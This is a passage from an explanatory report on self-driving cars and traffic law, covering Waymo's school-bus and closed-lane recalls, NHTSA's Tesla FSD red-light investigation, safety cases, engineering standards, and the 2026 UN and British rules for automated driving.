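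Waymo found the cause itself in October, while analysing an increase in cars passing school buses. By then, media had reported that a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Georgia, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In late November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka wrote to Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Topka asked whether Waymo would do so. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

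### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

About two months after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

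Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier. It was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and there was no crash.

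On this account, the cause was wrong information. The car stopped, as the rule required, and sent the assistant the right question, but the assistant's answer led the software to treat the rule's condition as unmet. Waymo's November change to the ranking couldn't prevent this, because the software has no conflict to resolve when its data shows no active school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which would include why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

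An onboard monitor that relied on the same answer would also have recorded the drive as lawful. The NTSB had independent video, and the bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms.

Waymo could make such errors less likely by requiring stronger evidence before a car leaves a bus than before it stops for one. For example, the car could send the question to a second assistant if its cameras still detected flashing lights. An unnecessary wait usually lasts less than a minute, while passing a bus wrongly can put a child at risk. But if an assistant's "No" could never override the car's detection, assistants couldn't help when the car mistook a parked bus for one that was loading children.

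### The federal query after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The agency will also assess what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. In late November, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) still reported that investigators wanted to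 determine whether the fix was adequate.

A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period between the fix and the query contained about nine months of school. Suppose there were 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after it:

before: 10 / 2 = 5 a month

after: 15 / 9 ≈ 1.7 a month

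In this invented case, 60 per cent of the incidents came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell by two thirds. Waymo's fleet also grew during 2026, so the rate per car would have fallen further. Even so, 15 incidents would be too many for a problem the company had reported as solved.

The later incidents may also have other causes, such as the wrong answer in January. Waymo's engineers found the original fault while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed buses, which suggests that the cars sometimes did so before the August release too. If so, fully fixing the ranking would still have left some violations.

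Waymo's figure has a similar weakness. The eight months from March to November include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A car also gets a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but some violations may have gone undetected.

News reports on the query repeated the Austin count of 19 in November 2026, but Topka's email had cited the same number a year earlier. The count therefore probably includes nothing later than the first week after the fix, and is little help in judging how the updated cars behaved.

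### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered motorway lanes that road crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes two groups of incidents. One group was in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones six times on two days in April 2026. Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the signs, so these are cases of wrong facts.

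On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. These are different faults. With the first, a car might detect the cones but still drive between them to avoid a slow vehicle ahead, while with the second it would treat the closed lane as open. The filing doesn't give a cause for each car, so outsiders can't tell which fault affected which car.

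Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other motorway hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is useful despite the uncertainty because a slower car has more time to correct a mistake and does less damage if it hits something.

Waymo resumed motorway driving on 25 June and finished updating its cars four days later. But the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.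 Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide.

The second recall, numbered 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and attributed them to unusual circumstances. It had no final remedy when it filed the recall, so the cars stay off motorways. This restriction should prevent the violation while it lasts, but it doesn't correct the cars' behaviour or reveal the cause. The public accounts don't show whether the autumn incidents came from wrong facts, wrong ranking or both.

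In one incident that contributed to California's ban, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. In a rolling roadblock, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes of a motorway to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by a first encounter with such a roadblock, but slowing down and staying behind the police.

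Waymo may not have written a rule for this situation. A car can have rules for speed limits, lane markings and emergency vehicles that need to get past, but none for police who want everyone to stay behind them. Or Waymo may have written such a rule, but the software failed to recognise the manoeuvre. In that case a new rule wouldn't help, because the car couldn't tell a roadblock from an ordinary patrol car changing lanes.

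### An officer who disappears from view

On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another over how its cars respond to police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall.

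The formula for police signals in the section on writing rules would allow this error if a car applied it to what its cameras detect at each moment. The formula defined

wait = officer-says-stop or (no officer signalling and red)

Suppose an officer stops a car at a green light, and a lorry then passes between them. The cameras no longer detect the officer, so *officer-says-stop* becomes false. The light is green, so *wait* is false too, and the formula lets the car go. A person would remember the order and assume it still applied.

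A better rule keeps the order in force until someone changes it:

G((officer-says-stop and before) → (before W officer-releases))

If the officer leaves without waving the car on, the car waits indefinitely. The designer therefore has to specify how long an unseen order lasts, or how the car can tell that the officer has gone.

"Missing rule" seems the best label for the fault in Waymo's car, because better cameras can't see through a lorry and the car needs a rule for what to assume while its view is blocked. The published accounts don't describe Waymo's code, so the fault may have been different.

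### Rolling through stop signs by design

The clearest deliberate departure from the law is a Tesla feature in an early test version of Full Self-Driving. It let cars drive through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if the software detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update.

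The software did what its designers intended, so verifying it against Tesla's specification would have found nothing wrong, even though the specification itself conflicted with the law. The conditions on the feature suggest that Tesla thought a car could serve the aim of a stop sign without obeying it, as many human drivers seem to think when they roll through an empty junction. D'Amato and colleagues' objection applies directly because a company had chosen which traffic law its cars would follow.

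Deliberate departures are easier to fix than the other kinds of violation. Tesla only had to switch the feature off, without improving the car's perception or discovering an unexpected interaction between rules.

### Tesla cars at red lights

NHTSA opened a much larger investigation of Tesla on 7 October 2025. It covers the supervised and earlier test versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla had installed in about 2.9 million vehicles. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible for obeying the law.

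NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, of which 14 involved a crash or fire. The crashes injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most of the incidents came from complaints to the agency, and the rest came from the media or from crash reports that companies must file under a standing NHTSA order.

The two most common problems were failures at red lights and driving into lanes meant for oncoming traffic, for example during a turn or across a double yellow line. In 18 complaints and one media report, people alleged that a car had failed to stop fully for a red light, stay stopped, or correctly detect or display the light's colour. In six crash reports, a car with FSD engaged entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries.

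Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned of this partly through the state's police and transport authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. It understood that Tesla had since taken action there. Repeated failures in one place suggest a cause specific to that junction, such as an unusual arrangement of lights or an error in the map. In either case, the software would have been acting on wrong facts about the junction, but NHTSA hasn't published a cause. A fix for one junction doesn't show that the software can handle others with the same layout.

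At least some of the cars that crashed seem to have stopped completely before entering on red, which makes it less likely that they missed the junction altogether. The software may have applied another lane's green light to its own lane, or it may have classified the light correctly and still planned to move. An end-to-end network may have no written rule or ranking to inspect, so investigators have to rely on the car's logs.

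NHTSA asked for those logs in December in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which requires Tesla to supply a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline must show how the system classified the lights, signs and lane markings, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. Investigators could use this information to distinguish violations caused by wrong facts from those caused by wrong decisions. When NHTSA sent the request, it had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports, and the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. Until NHTSA publishes its findings, the fairest classification of these violations is "cause unknown".

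The driver's legal responsibility doesn't settle whether the system is defective. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD makes some manoeuvres so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't prevent them. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do at a red light. Suppose a car waiting at the line suddenly accelerates at 2 m/s². It covers 2.25 metres in the first 1.5 seconds, so a driver who takes that long to react may brake only after the car has crossed the line. If the car is instead approaching a red light at speed, it may look to the driver as if it is about to brake until it is too late to stop comfortably.

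The request therefore asks Tesla, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. If so, the driver failed to supervise the car properly, though Tesla's poor warnings may have made this more likely. If not, supervision was not a real safeguard in that situation.

### What the counts leave out

Complaints and citations can prove that a violation happened, and several at one place can help to find the cause. They can't show how often a system breaks a rule without the number of chances it had to break it. For Waymo's school-bus fault,

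citations = buses met × share passed illegally × share of violations cited

The recall report gives 12 for the left side and no values for the three terms on the right. Suppose the authorities cited half of the violations, which would make 24 in all. The cars would then have illegally passed 1.2 per cent of the stopped buses they met if they met 2,000, but only about 0.05 per cent if they met 50,000.

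The share of violations that lead to citations can change even if the vehicles drive the same way. Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. A district that fits cameras to more of its buses will probably record more violations, and one without cameras may record hardly any. Counts also differ between organisations. Austin documented 19 incidents, Waymo judged itself at fault for 12 citations, and, according to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's later summary lists eight citations from Austin. These numbers may all be correct, since not every incident leads to a citation and some violations may have had other causes.

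For Tesla, the driver adds another term:

reports = red lights met × share the system would run × share the driver fails to prevent × share reported

If the system on its own would run one red light in 10,000 and drivers prevent nine out of ten of these violations, the cars run one in 100,000. Removing the driver would raise the rate tenfold without any change to the software. A good record with supervision is therefore weak evidence about how the system would perform alone. If the record is bad, the cause may be the software, inattentive drivers or both.

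The 58 incidents among 2.9 million vehicles, or one for every 50,000, can't be treated as a violation rate, because some owners rarely switch FSD on and a driver who brakes in time may not bother to complain. The 14 crashes or fires also don't show that about a quarter of violations end badly, because companies must report certain crashes but nobody has to report an uneventful red-light violation. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged, which would help, but the agency would also need an estimate of how many traffic lights those miles included, since a long motorway journey may include none.

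Six vehicles passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street, and only one was a Waymo, so human drivers break the rule too. But the NTSB investigated that stop because a Waymo had passed the bus, so the stop can't show whether Waymo cars or human drivers break the rule more often. A fair comparison would take all the school bus stops filmed by the same cameras, count the Waymo cars and the human drivers that were required to stop, and calculate the share of each that didn't.

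Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the report gives no figures. The fault would be unacceptable even if the cars passed buses illegally less often than people do. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas all 3,067 cars had the same defect and could repeat it wherever they met a school bus in similar circumstances. Because the cars shared the defect, Waymo was also able to correct every car within 13 days, which no authority could do for human drivers.

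Counts of violations also omit harm that occurs when no rule is broken. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. If the car was obeying every traffic rule at the time, the collision won't appear in any count of violations.

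## How a safety case connects rules to safety

A car can obey every traffic rule and still hit a child, so evidence that it obeys them doesn't establish that it is safe. Some researchers, such as Irvine (2023) in *Structured natural language*, assume that a region's rules of the road define safe behaviour for an automated car. This assumption reasonably limits the scope of a paper about how to write rules down, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a car on public roads needs a reason to believe it.

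A *safety case* is a document that sets out such reasons. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for engineers, describes it as a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, together with arguments and evidence for that claim. The arguments matter as much as the evidence, because 100,000 simulations without a failure are only weak evidence of safety until someone explains why the simulations resemble real driving.

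### A safety case for red lights

Suppose a developer wants to support this claim: "Within its operating conditions, the car responds safely and lawfully to red lights." The safety case divides it into five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The encoded rule is right. | A legal review, formulas from two separate teams, reconstructed crashes | Both teams make the same mistake, or the law changes. |
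| The car perceives the signal. | Drives at many junctions, checked against the true colour of the light | Few of the drives took place in heavy rain. |
| The planner obeys the rule. | A proof about the model, simulations with correct inputs | The code differs from the model. |
| The car handles exceptions. | Staged tests with police officers, ambulances and failed lights | An exception is missing from the list. |
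| The developer catches failures in service. | Roadside cameras, audits of the cars' logs, citations | The monitor relies on the car's own perception. |

The argument is that a wrong response at a red light must come from a wrong rule, a misread signal, a planner that doesn't follow the rule, or a mishandled exception. Monitoring the system in service limits how long any of these faults can last.

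The developer can also put numbers on the claims. Suppose it promises at most 10 wrong responses per million red lights, and divides this allowance as follows:

misread signals 5 + planner errors 1 + mishandled exceptions 4 = 10 per million

Adding the three fault rates is safe even if the faults are related, because any overlap makes the true total smaller. By the 3/*n* calculation for clean encounters, the developer needs 600,000 red lights without a misread signal and 3 million without a planner error. Simulation can supply most of the 3 million, since testing the planner requires only correct inputs.

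Exceptions need less testing than one might expect. If they arise at one red light in 10,000, a million red lights include 100 exceptions, of which the car is allowed to mishandle 4. To show a failure rate below 4 per cent, the car must handle about 75 exceptions without a mistake. A fleet that meets 40,000 red lights a day would encounter 75 exceptions in about 19 days.

But this is a weak promise to the people involved. A police officer directing traffic is unlikely to accept a car that ignores one signal in 25, even if it meets its target for red lights as a whole. The overall promise is also less certain than its parts. Each of the three bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the developer can be only 85 per cent confident that all three hold.

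The arithmetic doesn't test whether the rule is right, because a wrong formula also makes the tester's count of "wrong responses" wrong.

The claim about exceptions is still the weakest of the five. Lawmakers chose the basic red-light rule, and more than a century of traffic supports it. But the 75 clean encounters include only situations that someone recognised as exceptions. If nobody thought of a firefighter waving traffic through, that situation was never tested. Monitoring may reveal the omission, but only after a car has encountered that situation.

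A safety case also applies to only one version of the software. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when an update to the cars' predictions changed the effect of an existing priority. A developer therefore has to reconsider the claims about the planner even when an update changes only another component.

When a system gains new abilities, its safety case needs new claims. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers safety case templates for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language, and applies them to a research system called SimLingo. ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns images and words into movements.) The developer of such a car would have to show that it stays stopped at a red light even when a passenger says, "Go on, nobody's coming."

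### Which standard would catch a bad rule?

Developers draw on several engineering standards to decide what belongs in a safety case. They differ mainly in the kind of fault they address.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. As *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard, developers analyse the hazards, set safety goals, rate each goal and trace every requirement to a test. The rating depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could regain control. If a driverless car could lose its brakes while approaching a red light, the goal of preventing this would get a high rating, so the developer might fit a second, independent braking system.

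ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a red light when the sun is behind the light. The standard also addresses foreseeable misuse and gaps in the system's specification. Developers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that turn a limitation into a hazard, and then change the design or restrict where the car operates.

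UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, whether a claim in the case is false. The standard doesn't specify how safe the product must be or which traffic rules it should contain.

Four faults show how the standards divide the work:

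| Fault | Standard most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| A memory error deletes the command to brake. | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun hides the red light from the camera. | ISO 21448 |
| A rule tells the car to drive on if it can't find a light that is on its map. | ISO 21448 |
| A rule lets the car roll through a stop sign when nobody is near. | UL 4600, if the safety case claims that the car is lawful |

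The last two are rules that were implemented correctly but chosen badly. The rule about undetected lights resembles the one in Autoware's documentation. An analysis limited to malfunctions could miss the problem, because the software does what its specification requires. An ISO 21448 analysis should catch it by examining what happens when glare hides a red light.

The rolling stop is harder to catch because ISO 21448 covers harm, not legality. Tesla's engineers could have argued that their feature was harmless. A reviewer of the safety case could reject the feature without disputing that argument, because the feature contradicts the claim that the car obeys the law. The reviewer would not have this reason to reject it if the developer claimed only that the car was safe.

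The Safety Critical Systems Club addresses badly chosen rules more directly. One of its objectives for autonomous systems is that "acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", where the platform might be a self-driving car. The developer can then check the rules against that definition. The club admits that its objectives are based more on theory than on practice.

*Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, from BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives newer guidance on designing, testing and monitoring cars at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the car signals them to. The guidance doesn't cover systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published.

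### The UN rules of 2026

Regulators are now making safety cases compulsory. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two because they serve different groups of countries. No. 185 will bind countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and each will recognise the others' approvals. No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. A country that decides it can't must tell the UN forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

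Neither text was immediately binding on carmakers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the framework would enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice for No. 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect after that period, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

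Both texts require four main things of a manufacturer:

- a *safety management system*, meaning audited procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout a vehicle's life;
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk;
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft of No. 26 sets no numerical performance requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't comply just by passing a list of tests. As *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving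 Systems* (2025) explains, the manufacturer has to meet general requirements with a convincing argument and quantified evidence.

Who judges a safety case depends on the country. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a government approval authority reviews it under No. 185, while a designated assessor may review it under No. 26.

Sandhu and colleagues report that the texts also forbid cars to change how they drive by learning on the road. If each car kept changing after the tests, the evidence in the safety case would soon be out of date.

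### Traffic law in the UN rules

The draft of No. 26 states that the driving behaviour of an automated driving system "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The rules also require the system to obey traffic law. These requirements can conflict, for example when a car could avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line. Sandhu and colleagues list both avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law, without ranking them.

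The word "cause" is open to dispute, much as it is in RSS. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal to stop using a collision as an example of a failure to meet the driving requirements, because other road users cause some collisions and some are unavoidable, such as when someone suddenly appears in front of the car. The reasoning is sound, but the manufacturer usually has the best data on who caused a collision and also has a stake in the answer.

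Draft guidance deals with one kind of departure from the ordinary rules, which is obeying the police and other officials. An officer may, for example, order a car past a red light. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain proposed that a car must be able to detect and respond to instructions such as "pull over", "give way" and "move out of the way". The manufacturer could let a remote operator respond, or let the officer drive the car. The guidance doesn't cover the case where a car has an ambulance behind it and no officer is nearby to give an order.

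A related draft clarifies the duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. Slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn can make other drivers adjust their speed, but under the British wording this is normal interaction, not a violation.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run vehicle and driver licensing, wanted the draft to include a stronger duty to obey the law. In February 2026, it asked for an explicit requirement to obey every traffic safety law that applies where the car is driving, "not merely those incorporated into the GTR itself" (AAMVA, 2026). It also wanted manufacturers to update their software when local laws change, and an international database of violations.

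A database like that would fill a gap in reporting. The reportable events that Sandhu and colleagues mention include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating conditions. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does none of these things. The violation may still be reportable as a failure to meet the driving requirements, a separate category, but only if somebody notices it.

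In driver-assistance rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, regulators accept that full compliance with traffic rules "might not be fully achievable" because those rules are complex and differ between countries. They treat the driver's continued involvement as compensation. A Level 4 car has no such driver, so its developer has to compensate by restricting where the car operates or by showing that the remaining violations are rare enough.

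China has proposed testing compliance in more detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a method with 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria. It applies the same traffic rules to automated cars as to human drivers. Testing against this many criteria should expose more violations than relying on a general promise to obey the law. But a car that met all 398 might still be unsafe in a situation that none of them described.

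### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The UN rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. A manufacturer has to decide what that driver would have done, and small differences in the answer can change whether the car is judged safe enough.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). If the imaginary driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

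13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27.7 metres

and the driver stops in time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver needs 34.6 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h is worse than the first driver and better than the second.

Under draft UN guidance, the manufacturer chooses the method and must explain the choice. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* distinguishes approaches based on a reference driver, as in this example, from those based on behaviour, and presumes neither to be better. A reference driver gives a clear result but can make the test too narrow. If the comparison starts when the pedestrian steps out, it ignores whether a careful driver would already have slowed on seeing a child at the kerb. A behaviour-based approach can take this into account, but it relies more on an assessor's judgement.

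Some authorities are adapting human driving tests for automated vehicles. The June 2026 British consultation, *Automated vehicles*, reports that the Dutch approval authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to start training as driving examiners. Britain's driving test and vehicle approval agencies have used the framework that examiners use to develop a list of competencies for automated vehicles.

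Human driving tests are short because examiners can assume a lot about people. Someone who stops for one officer will probably stop for another in a different uniform. An assessor can't assume this about a neural network, so supporting the same conclusion takes far more evidence for an automated car than for a learner.

### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain plans to check vehicles against the UN regulation and then, separately, to decide whether each can drive "safely and legally" under its 2024 Act. The consultation proposes ten principles for judging safety. Under these, a self-driving vehicle should:

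1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within its design limits;
10. take account of the place where it operates.

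The first principle is that vehicles should "use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code". It mentions speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions, but no exception for safety. In one respect it is stricter than the law, because it also covers the Highway Code's "should" rules.

Principle 6 can conflict with Principle 1 in an emergency. It requires that when a risk arises, the vehicle "should seek to minimise the potential for harm". If a car can avoid a cyclist only by mounting the pavement, Principle 1 requires it to stay on the road, but Principle 6 may require it to leave. The principles are unranked, in the rulebook sense. Principle 8 adds a duty to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other officials.

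The minister can settle such conflicts case by case, because the Act requires "particular regard" to the principles rather than strict compliance with each. But a developer has to program the car before the minister decides anything. One sentence on when avoiding harm comes before obeying a traffic rule would help developers more than any of the ten principles does now.

The draft relies on behaviour that assessors can test before authorisation. The government considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because early British fleets are unlikely to drive enough to demonstrate it. The right benchmark also varies between types of road, and collision statistics arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions.

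These reasons are practical and may not last. Once large fleets are operating in Britain, the minister will have to report each year on whether they have made the roads safer. That will require much the same data as a target would.

### Waymo's crash record

The consultation supports its case for automated vehicles with figures from Waymo. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, the company's researchers found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. They also found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo has since reported a total of more than 200 million miles, and these figures cover less than a third of them.

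The method is to divide crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates, with corrections for crashes not reported to the police. A separate study used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Claims are a useful check because people whose cars are damaged have a reason to report it. Waymo provided the data for this study too.

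Such large differences are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do, but they don't answer every question that a safety case has to address. The consultation warns that the results come from one operator, outside Britain, and may not apply to others. It also notes problems with benchmarks, since collision records can be incomplete and risk varies between roads. Respondents to an earlier call for evidence, which the government summarised in *Automated vehicles*, pointed out that statistics on human drivers don't separate out the conditions in which an automated car operates. If the benchmark includes icy nights when the robotaxis stayed parked, the comparison overstates their safety relative to human drivers.

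The comparison is also with the wrong driver. Principle 10 of the British draft calls for comparisons with drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", but the Waymo benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose careful drivers have half as many serious crashes per mile as average drivers. Relative to the average, Waymo's rate is 0.15, so relative to careful drivers it is

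0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3

which is still 70 per cent lower. Waymo would lose its advantage only if careful drivers had fewer than 15 per cent of the average number of crashes. The true figure is unknown, partly because nobody has agreed on who counts as careful.

Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles to reveal much. A fleet that drove this far without a death could, at 95 per cent confidence, still have a rate as high as

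3 / 56.7 million ≈ 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles

American roads as a whole have a little over one.

Crash rates also provide almost no evidence of compliance. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, so the fault would not have changed the crash comparison. Evidence of compliance can also mislead about safety, because a car that brakes needlessly at every junction may commit no infractions but be hit from behind more often. A safety case that claims both safety and lawfulness needs both kinds of evidence.

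### Can fewer injuries excuse more infractions?

Consider the imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars that drives 50 million miles and commits 500 infractions in a year. Suppose that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and these cars have one:

human drivers: 4 × 50 = 200 injury crashes

automated cars: 1 × 50 = 50 injury crashes

If people drove the same miles instead, there would be 150 more injury crashes. Anyone who thinks traffic law exists mainly to prevent injuries has a strong reason to keep this fleet running. Human drivers also commit many infractions that nobody records, so banning the cars might not reduce traffic violations.

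The counterargument is that the infractions didn't prevent the 150 crashes. The cars are safer because they have no driver who could be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and they would be just as safe if they stopped for school buses. A good average can also hide a new danger to a particular group. Children getting off school buses gain little from a fall in collisions between cars at junctions. The British draft reflects this concern by stating that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

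The law mostly supports the second answer. Britain's Act requires vehicles to drive safely *and* legally, so extra safety can't make up for breaking the law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, likewise has separate tests for avoiding collisions and for obeying traffic rules. A car that does well on the collision tests must still give way when it leaves a parking space.

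A fleet's crash record is relevant to how a regulator should respond to infractions. If a fleet prevents many injuries, withdrawing it because of one fault could do more harm than restricting it until the developer fixes the fault. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways, where they kept entering closed lanes, rather than from every street. But a developer who wants to keep breaking a rule needs evidence that breaking that particular rule reduces harm, which the fleet's overall record can't provide.

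### The problem of one-sided arguments

The manufacturer writes the safety case and wants approval, so it has a strong incentive to choose favourable evidence. Some respondents to the British call for evidence objected to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with how the state licenses drivers and regulates medicines. They were a minority. Of the 53 who answered the question about the government's plan for using the principles before deployment, 23 per cent disagreed with the plan and 45 per cent agreed.

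The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but in his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed serious fire hazards. The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

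The usual safeguard is independent review. UL 4600 requires it, approval authorities will carry it out under UN Regulation No. 185, and AAMVA wants outside reviewers and public summaries for American safety cases. Review helps only if the reviewers have the time, skill and data to challenge the case. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case accepted it without checking it properly.

Defenders also point out that fixed tests can be just as one-sided. In the EU's tests for self-parking cars, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" placed in its path. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Under a literal reading, a car that can't detect a crawling toddler could pass by stopping for something larger. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra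 tests, so it could reject this. But it would have to ask why the manufacturer chose that object, which is the kind of question a safety case is supposed to answer.

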